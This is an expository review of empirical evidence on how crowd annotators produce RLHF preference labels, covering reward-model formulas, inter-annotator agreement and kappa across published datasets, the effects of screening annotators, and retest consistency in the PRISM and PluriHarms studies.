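# How Crowd Annotators Produce Preference Labels: The Empirical Evidence

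## What a preference label is, and four accounts of what it records

A preference label records that someone judged one answer from a language model to be better than another answer to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels, mostly from paid annotators, and use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the labels to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would score an answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores.

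Developers use preference labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. No program can settle, for example, which of two condolence letters is kinder. People can often pick the better letter even when they could not have written it. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives this as a core reason why the labels work so well.

It is less clear what the annotator's choice records. Developers see the same click whether the annotator is stating an opinion of the two answers, trying to teach the model something, trying to push the model in a direction the annotator favours, or clicking more or less at random.

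### One labelling task

NVIDIA has published one of the fullest descriptions of annotation work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides 40,476 labelled comparisons and the guidelines the annotators followed.

An annotator on this project saw a prompt, usually one that a real user had typed to a chatbot, and answers from two different models. The annotator first checked whether the task was usable, and skipped it if the prompt contained private data, asked for medical or legal advice, or asked about events after July 2024. The annotator then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and justified the helpfulness score in writing. After that, the annotator compared the two answers on a six-step scale that ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and had no midpoint, or chose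 a separate option if both answers were very poor. Finally, the annotator gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. Annotators could use a search engine but not a language model.

Annotators had rules for much of this. They were to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, with length and complexity last. In one worked example, about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly named Spain but got the date and city wrong was to rank above one that named England but got both right. If annotators considered two answers tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. Their written reasons had to open with a set formula and avoid phrases like "I think that".

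More than 6,400 people in 77 countries labeled the pairs through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI set pay by project, skill and local living costs, while Translated's active annotators earned at least their local minimum wage. Three to five annotators judged each pair. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two steps. For the remaining pairs, the published label is the average of the three judgments, so it may not match what any one annotator chose.

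*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a different method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saved effort because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most had no second label to average in.

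### From clicks to scores

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, calls it the "backbone of reward modeling". Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, annotators should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. OpenAI set the zero point so that answers written by its contractors had an average score of 0.

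Developers train the reward model on many labelled pairs, adjusting it to reduce a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the total penalty is smallest when A scores about 1 point higher than B, so training moves the difference between their scores towards that value.

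This process discards a good deal of information. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, after which "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. The formula also has no term for who the annotator was, what the instructions were, or why the annotator chose one answer. If annotators split evenly, the formula scores the two answers as equally good, even if half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B.

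In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, but they still have to assume something about what a label means.

### Four accounts of the click

The simplest assumption is that a label is a report of the annotator's judgment of the two answers. If so, an annotator who sees the same pair a week later should mostly choose the same answer. The choice also shouldn't depend on whether the label will be used to train a model, included in a survey or not used at all. Some inconsistency is to be expected because, as Lambert points out, preferences drift during and after labelling. But if annotators repeated their choices barely more often than expected by chance,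 it would be hard to call their labels reports.

Annotators could also be using labels to teach. A parent may praise a child's first crooked letter but not an equally crooked one a year later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two older methods that treat human feedback differently. TAMER treats it as a measure of how good an action is, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than what the learner currently tends to do. Under COACH, an action worth 5 points gets +2 when the learner's usual action is worth 3, and −1 when the usual action is worth 6. So if annotators are teaching, their labels should depend on what the learner already does.

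Teaching is hard to detect when annotators compare pairs of answers, because the model's usual level is the same for both answers and cancels out. An answer worth 5 beats an answer worth 4 whether the model's usual answer is worth 3 or 6. Teaching would have to affect the labels in some other way, such as an annotator exaggerating the strength of a preference, or picking the weaker answer because the stronger one repeats a fault that training should remove. An experimenter could look for this by keeping the pair fixed and changing what annotators believe about the model.

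Strategic steering also aims at the trained model, but the annotator goes against their own judgment of the answers to get an outcome they want. Someone might find answer A better and still choose B, a refusal, because they would like chatbots to stay out of politics. Steering should increase with the annotator's stake in the result, and presumably with their influence over it, which varies a lot between projects. InstructGPT's reward model drew on about 33,000 training prompts, so an even split would have given each contractor some 800 of them. In NVIDIA's project, an even split would have given each annotator roughly 20 to 30 judgments on the pairs that survived filtering. NVIDIA also discarded outliers, so an annotator who exaggerated a preference risked having that judgment thrown out. Both teaching and steering require the annotator to know that the labels will be used for training.

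Finally, noise is variation that carries no information about which answer is better. It should not repeat when the same person sees the pair again, and it should average out. If each of several annotators independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three gets it right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Noise can shrink the gap between the scores a reward model gives two answers without changing which one ranks higher. If 90% of careful annotators would choose A but a fifth of all labels are coin flips, the share for A falls to 82% and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5.

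Shared bias, an error that many annotators make in the same direction, fits none of these accounts neatly. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the worse of two answers because it sounds more confident. A majority vote of five then picks the worse answer even more often, 84% of the time. The error should recur if annotators see the same pair again, as a report would, and it need not involve any thought about the model. Probably the best description is that a biased label can be a sincere report based on a poor cue, where the annotator mistakenly believes the confident answer is better. Annotators who satisfice, doing just enough to finish, add noise if they click at random and shared bias if they all use the same shortcut.

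High consistency when annotators see the same pair twice is therefore evidence against noise, but it does not show that the annotators were right.

### Whose judgment the annotator reports

A sincere label can record the annotator's own taste or a standard set by the employer. If an NVIDIA annotator loves long answers but chooses the shorter of two responses they consider otherwise tied, because that is the employer's standard, the label accurately records that standard rather than the annotator's taste.

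In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that a system's designers can give annotators. In the extension model, annotators try to answer as the designers would, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence model, annotators supply information the designers lack, either about the world (is this dose of medicine correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people here find this offensive?). In the authority model, annotators are a representative sample of the public, a "mini-legislature" whose choices give the designers reason to act even when the designers disagree.

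The annotators' role determines how to interpret disagreement. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a dissenting label is a mistake, and it makes sense to check annotators against answers the designers have prepared. If annotators hold authority, dissent is part of the result, and removing outliers discards judgments that the process was meant to collect.

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged as much: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under evidence. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not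 filter them by agreement. But it kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' independent judgment, though perhaps unavoidably.

Annotators often have to guess which role they are in. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that annotators who read this will likely be unsure whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators in this field often agree so little, but did not test this. NVIDIA's guidelines are far more detailed but still inconsistent. One passage lets annotators choose based on length when answers tie on every higher-ranked criterion, while another requires them to prefer the shorter answer.

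Coyne's three roles describe how designers treat labels, whereas report, teaching, steering and noise describe what annotators do, and the two may not match. A company may intend extension, for example, while its annotators label by personal taste. The authority role also resembles steering. Coyne's examples of suitable wording include "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", which encourages annotators to think about the trained model. Annotators who answer that question honestly are still reporting. They are steering only if they give an answer they do not believe in order to get the model they want.

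Changing the instructions could separate taste from rule-following, whereas showing annotators the same pair twice will not, since either should produce the same label both times. OpenAI came close to this test when it asked contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of rules could label the same pair in opposite ways without their own preference changing. But OpenAI changed the instructions for practical reasons, not as an experiment, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study. In 2026 Lambert still listed it as an open question whether annotators follow instructions or their own values.

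### Which labels the public can see

Researchers can study only the labels available to them, and most of these are not the ones used to train commercial chatbots. Anthropic released its early helpful-and-harmless comparisons in 2022, volunteers built the multilingual Open Assistant set in 2023, and NVIDIA has published several HelpSteer sets. The well-known preference datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar contain no human judgments, because the language model GPT-4 labelled them.

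According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and outsiders do not know how laboratories balance human labels against AI labels in their latest models. Vendors' contracts often forbid releasing the data. Laboratories usually keep their instructions to annotators private too. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy and posted it on his site.

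Companies also seem to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 AI companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose, including what instructions they give to data workers. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The questions and the list of companies changed between the two editions, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but most of the companies that appeared in both scored lower in 2025.

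Most evidence about annotators therefore comes from research datasets and crowd platforms, and applying it to a laboratory's private labels assumes that the two groups of annotators behave alike. The groups may overlap, since Scale AI supplied annotators to both OpenAI and NVIDIA. But even within NVIDIA's dataset, the ratings from Scale AI's annotators cluster around a clear "better" for one answer or the other, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though Translated's prompts may simply have been easier.

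## Agreement between annotators, from the first OpenAI and Anthropic datasets to 2026

If preference labels reflect a shared standard, two people who judge the same pair of answers should usually choose the same one. OpenAI and Anthropic measured how often this happens in their early datasets, and other groups have done so since. People choosing between two answers typically agree on 63 to 80% of pairs, while random choices would match on 50%. The published rates are easy to misread because some are for agreement between annotators and others are for agreement between annotators and the researchers who hired them.

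### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Annotators from Scale AI read a text and chose the best of four ways to continue or summarise it. The researchers later checked the labels on two tasks, writing cheerful continuations of book passages and summarising Reddit posts. Two researchers answered 100 queries that five annotators had each answered. The two researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on continuations and 61% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

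The paper gives conflicting figures for the annotators. According to the main text, researchers agreed with annotators 38% of the time on continuations and 46% on summaries. An appendix table lists those same numbers as the rates at which annotators agreed with each other, and puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 44% and 38%. The table is probably right, since it separates all the groups and gives margins of error. Either way, agreement involving annotators was well below agreement among researchers.

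Ziegler and colleagues blamed part of this on the task. An annotator choosing among four flawed summaries must decide which flaw matters most, and even honest people, including the researchers, struggle to do that consistently.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and supervised their annotators much more closely. They paid by the hour, starting with training. During training, annotators were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Annotators now compared two summaries at a time.

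On one set of comparisons, where both summaries came from the same small model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

Annotators' agreement with the researchers varied around these averages, from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. In the hardest pairs, one trained model had written both summaries. In the easiest, one summary came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post. Researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of pairs, and on about 95% of pairs they had discussed.

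For InstructGPT, OpenAI moved from summaries to almost any request a user might type. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without taking the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

### Anthropic's 63%

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. They compared this with the higher rates in OpenAI's two papers, but only the summarisation paper has a comparable rate, because InstructGPT's 73% measures agreement between annotators.

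Several things may have kept the rate low. Anthropic looked at the 20 or so workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It did not select them for their agreement with anyone. The 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. With a sample of that size, the measured rate could easily be off by five points in either direction.

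Some of the disagreement may also come from researchers not knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves and picked the reply they wanted to continue with. A researcher reading a request for a dinner recipe afterwards would not know which ingredients the crowdworker had.

Crowdworkers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest mark. This should have raised the agreement rate, because the 63% covers only pairs on which the crowdworker had a fairly clear preference.

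### Correcting for chance

Ziegler's 61% and Stiennon's 73%, both for researchers judging summaries, look far apart. But the first involved four options and the second only two, so lucky matches were much more common in the second. Statisticians handle this with kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

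κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people match, and P_e is the share on which they would match by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

A recent dataset makes a convenient example. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports that AI systems had written. At least three experts judged each pair. Raw agreement was 71.4%. With two reports that are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so

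κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

The experts' raw agreement of 71.4% was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Lv and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, which gives the same figure here. If exactly three experts judged every pair, they were unanimous on 57% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous on 25%.

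Kappa can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators mark answers as harmful or harmless, each calls 90% of them harmless, and they agree on 90% of items. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.44, about the same as for the research reports. This is mostly not a problem for preference labels. If the two answers appear in random order, neither position should win much more often, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one.

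There is no standard kappa value for acceptable agreement. A common scale from 1977 calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted and that critics find fixed cutoffs too rigid for subjective tasks.

### More recent figures

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, found higher agreement than Lv and colleagues did. Three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with a tie as a third option, and agreed with each other on 77 to 80% of the pairs. Six language models that judged the same answers agreed with each other on 90 to 96%.

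The gap between the students and the research-report experts may be mostly due to the pairs they compared, because agreement depends heavily on which pairs annotators see. Jin and colleagues drew their answers from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept only the best two for each question, because close calls were more useful for their purpose.

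Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, saw the same effect within one dataset. Five annotators rated each of about 30,000 chatbot replies on how well it matched a professional writer's reply and whether it was reasonable. These are ratings rather than preference labels. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. Agreement was highest on replies the researchers had planted as checks, which were either random text or close paraphrases of the writer's reply. In a pilot, annotators had struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, which is the kind of comparison most preference datasets ask for, so the researchers instead asked for a yes or no on each reply.

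In two other public datasets, each pair of answers was labeled by more than one annotator, four in MultiPref and three to five in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives less weight to disagreements about how much better an answer is than to disagreements about which answer is better. The kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

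The table puts these results on one scale. In the last column, the values for Lv and Zhang are the published ones. The others are kappas calculated from raw agreement, assuming that every option was equally likely to win and that nobody declared a tie.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw agreement | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations | researchers with each other | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
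| | annotators with each other | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | annotators with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | annotators with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | annotators with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened annotators with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
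| | unscreened annotators with each other | 2 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Lv and colleagues | experts with each other | 2 | 71% | 0.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | annotators with each other | graded | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | annotators with each other | graded | – | 0.39 (weighted) |

After the correction, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020, but its annotators' agreement on summaries rose from 0.28 to 0.44.

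Agreement shows no clear trend after that. Experts in 2026 agreed about as well as OpenAI's annotators in 2020, though on a much harder task. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures stop in 2022, and the later ones come from research datasets. Agreement in the laboratories' current private data could be higher or lower.

### Different causes of the same rate

Very different situations can produce the same agreement rate, so a rate such as Anthropic's 63% is not enough to determine how accurate the annotators were.

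Suppose first that every pair has a better answer, and that each person independently finds it with probability p. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.63 could therefore mean that each person is right about three-quarters of the time (p = 0.755).

Agreement could also be 63% if 26% of pairs were so lopsided that everyone made the same choice and the other 74% were so close that people chose at random, since 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63. It could also be 63% if the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time.

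The annotators may not be making any mistakes. If 75.5% of people sincerely prefer one answer in each pair and 24.5% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 63% of the time.

What a developer should do depends on which of these explanations is true. If people make independent errors, buying more labels helps a lot, because a majority of five would be right 90% of the time. If people are choosing at random on most pairs, more labels add almost nothing, but picking the wrong answer does little harm because the two are about equally good. If people sincerely disagree, a majority vote overrules a quarter of them each time.

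Shared bias makes the agreement rate still harder to interpret. Suppose the annotators who are right 75.5% of the time are all fooled by confident but wrong answers on a fifth of the pairs. They agree on all of those pairs, so the overall agreement rate rises from 63% to 70%, even though accuracy falls from 75.5% to 60%.

Ziegler and colleagues may have encountered this. Their annotators strongly preferred summaries that copied sentences from the source over summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some annotators were simply checking for copying as a quick way to ensure accuracy. On the Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut. But the margins of error are wide, and on continuations annotators agreed more with the researchers than with each other.

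The six language models in Jin and colleagues' study may agree with one another so often because they make fewer careless errors than people, or because similar training has given them similar biases. Two of the three students agreed with most of the models more often than with either of the other students, which fits both explanations.

Comparing single annotators with majorities can rule out some explanations for disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three annotators 77%. If the disagreements had all been coin flips, the majority would have done no better than one person. If everyone, including the researchers, had made independent errors at the same rate, the majority should have reached 78%, very close to the observed 77%. So taking a majority vote removed some of what varied from person to person.

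But annotators may have disagreed because their preferences differed, not because some of them made errors. If 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary in each pair, a majority of three will usually side with them, and so will most researchers. The agreement rates would be the same as if the other 17% were errors. Comparing annotators with researchers also would not reveal a bias that both groups share.

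For similar reasons, agreement between annotators does not limit how accurate a reward model can be, as James warns. If InstructGPT's annotators made independent errors, their 73% agreement would mean that each was right 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match their labels 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward models matched 72% of the labels from annotators whose labels they had trained on and 70% from annotators they had never seen. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned what the annotators had in common.

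### What screening does to the rate

Many projects choose annotators partly by how often they agree with someone else, which changes what a later agreement rate means. If half of all applicants prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, two random applicants will agree half the time on pairs that differ only in length. If the researchers prefer brief answers and hire only applicants who match their choices, everyone hired will prefer brief answers, and agreement on those pairs will rise to 100% without anyone becoming more careful.

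After such screening, the agreement rate mostly measures how well the researchers found and trained people who judge as they do. That suits Coyne's extension model, but not the authority model, in which disagreement is part of the result.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired labelers for their agreement with researchers, gave them feedback on disagreements, dismissed poor performers, and then measured 77% agreement with researchers. Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers for agreement with its researchers, so part of the gap between OpenAI's 77% and Anthropic's 63% probably reflects OpenAI's hiring and training rather than differences in how well people judged.

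OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT was broader. Applicants had to rank answers and flag sensitive text as the researchers did, write good replies to delicate prompts, and say which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise. Surprisingly, the unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, so matching the researchers on a test did not guarantee unusually high agreement afterwards. The two groups may have judged different material, since the unscreened annotators produced no training data. Screening for sensitivity to many groups' concerns might also select people who notice different things.

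Screening annotators for agreement may not produce better training data either. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of annotators who agreed less with others, their reward model did not improve. They had already dismissed the worst performers, so the result is weak evidence about annotators who click at random, but it suggests that the labels they left out contained useful information.

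Researchers can also raise agreement after collecting the labels. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three closest judgments on each pair, which automatically raises agreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore those pairs to study them.

### Taste or error

Developers often treat a dissenting label as noise and let the majority label override it. Zhang and colleagues argue that most dissent in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is sincere. They looked at pairs on which annotators chose different answers and at least one had a strong preference, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

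The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 such pairs in each dataset. Three researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators were divided between a 356-word guide and a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Formatting, such as lists and headings, contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2.

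Unclear requests accounted for 20% and 22% of disagreements. When a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. The user could have wanted either. In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in only 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

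If this is right, the reward models trained on such data are overconfident. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's averaged five-point scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when they had strong and opposite preferences. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to favor one group of users' preferences almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

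There is stronger evidence that the dissent exists than that it is sincere. Researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, and they agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). More importantly, a plausible cause may not be the real one. If an annotator clicks at random on a pair where one answer is six times as long as the other, any resulting disagreement will look like a difference of taste about length. Ruling this out would require knowing how often answers also differ in length when annotators agree.

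An annotator's sincere preference can also be a mistake by the employer's standard, as when an NVIDIA annotator picks the longer of two tied answers. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues list can arise even between annotators who want the same thing from a chatbot, because they may guess differently about what a user they can't ask meant.

Still, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted only disagreements in which at least one annotator had a strong preference, and annotators who barely care which answer wins have little reason to choose "much better". A more direct test is retest consistency, which is how often an annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

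## The same annotator judging the same content twice: PRISM and PluriHarms

Retest consistency is hard to measure in public data, because the same annotator rarely judges the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. They searched for repeats and near-repeats in two datasets of scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found some surprising reversals, but several of their headline figures overstate how common these are. A different study ran a small retest of actual preference labels, which is easier to interpret. After three days, people preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

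### Two datasets of scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two versions of each reply for the participant to score. Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

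Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 requests to a chatbot for harm, from 0 to 100. The annotators saw no answers, but imagined that the chatbot had given an accurate and helpful one and judged by their own values how harmful that would be. A language model had written the requests in families of 11, each running from harmless to plainly harmful versions of the same idea, and the researchers kept at most two from each family.

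PRISM and PluriHarms both recruited annotators through the crowd platform Prolific and collected scores rather than choices between two answers. Applying their results to the preference labels of commercial laboratories therefore requires two inferences, from scores to choices and from Prolific annotators to the laboratories' own.

### Counting inconsistent pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. For PRISM, which contains exact repeats, they required a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they lowered the minimum to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard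 deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure includes many cases in which the annotator agreed with the researchers about which request was more harmful. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and one request to be more harmful in each of the other four. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator had scored that more harmful request more than 15 points higher. The appendix classifies these 106 cases as consistent. (The main text defines the category differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.) If they are not counted as inconsistent, the rate falls from 36% to 20%.

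Two of the PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 19.9% of similar pairs were inconsistent overall, but that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. A median can exceed the overall rate if a few people contribute many consistent pairs, but the appendix suggests another explanation. There, the same threshold of 0.9 yields 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The median probably comes from this larger pool. The reported average gap of 23.7 points seems to come from it too, because if the 547 consistent pairs in the smaller pool differed by 10 points on average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by an average of 79. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how the two pools relate.

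The larger pool of 43,933 pairs may not measure inconsistency. In PRISM, one person scored up to four models' answers to the same opening message, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and up to 48,066 pairs across the 8,011 conversations. If most of the 43,933 pairs are of this kind, the 54.9% shows only that people scored different answers differently, which was their task. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

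### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 44 of those 65 pairs, the same model had also written both answers. In these cases, an annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, and the two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. To explain these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues borrowed two ideas from the social sciences.

In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, as if many people had answered at random. Many apparently had no opinion, and an answer given without one is called a non-attitude. Later survey researchers found that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change substantially when a survey offers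 "I don't know" as an option. NVIDIA's scale had no such option and no midpoint.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of consulting one they already hold. Constructed preferences are sensitive to wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate.

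A label from a non-attitude carries no information about which answer is better, so it is noise. A label from a constructed preference is closer to a report, because the annotator sincerely holds the view at that moment, but the view might have been different an hour later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can still reasonably train on it.

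They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in reading or in using the scale, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In the most striking non-attitude, one person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". In one constructed preference, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer may have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In one of the mistakes, a person gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message, and the same person also scored it 1.

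### What the 44 cases can support

These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases because their scores were at least 15 points apart, and they do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. So the 57% can't be read as the share of non-attitudes among all labels, or even among repeated ones.

The researchers also did the classifying themselves, using rules that made much of the result inevitable. They looked for non-attitudes among exchanges that were generic or factual and gave people no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They found that all 18 generic exchanges were non-attitudes, and took this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference.

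Some of the repeated scores may have been given at the same time. In one published example, the model replies that it would be best to change the topic from slavery and racism, and the annotator gives this reply scores of 90 and 59. The person is unlikely to have had the same exchange, word for word, in two separate conversations. But after the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at once, and a model can produce the same text twice. The person may have scored two identical replies on one screen, perhaps assuming that they must differ somehow. That would be odd, but it would not show that the person's opinion changed between occasions.

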